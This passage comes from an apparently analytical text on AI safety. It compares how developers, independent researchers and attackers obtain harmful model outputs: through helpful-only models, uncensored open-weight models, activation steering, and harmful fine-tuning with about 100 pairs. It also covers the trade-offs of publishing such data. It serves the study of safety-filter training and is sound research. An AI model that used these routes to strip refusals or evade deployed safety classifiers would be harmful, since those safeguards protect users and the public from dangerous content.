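Developers generally keep helpful-only models internal, but anyone can download uncensored models. Activation steering and Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection require control over how a model generates text, which people have with open-weight models but not with an ordinary chat service. Attackers can therefore use every source described here except helpful-only models.

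Those models give their developers an advantage. In the earlier formula for yield, their compliance is close to 100% and the loss from jailbreaking is zero. A developer can use its newest model before outsiders have access, and can collect 50,000 answers without risking a ban. It can also check the resulting filter on real traffic, as Anthropic did before deploying its production classifiers.

This advantage does little against an attacker who only wants to remove a model's refusals, since about 100 mediocre pairs are enough. An attacker who needs expert answers can use an uncensored model a few months behind the best closed ones. Defenders also need more varied data than attackers do, because a filter has to recognize harms and wording that its developers didn't think of, while an attacker may need just one request that the filter misses.

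Deshpande and colleagues argue that defenders can use steered data more easily than attackers, who also have to evade deployed safety systems. This holds for attacks through a company's service, but someone running an open-weight model privately has no such system to evade.

Independent researchers share little of the developers' advantage. *SafeAligner*, Chae and colleagues and the study with the 4chan posts all got their harmful text from models with about seven or eight billion parameters. Companies could publish better data, but attackers could then use it for harmful fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues and Murphy and colleagues did with published collections in their experiments. Deshpande and colleagues released their code but not the steered text, so anyone who wants the data has to use computing power to recreate it.
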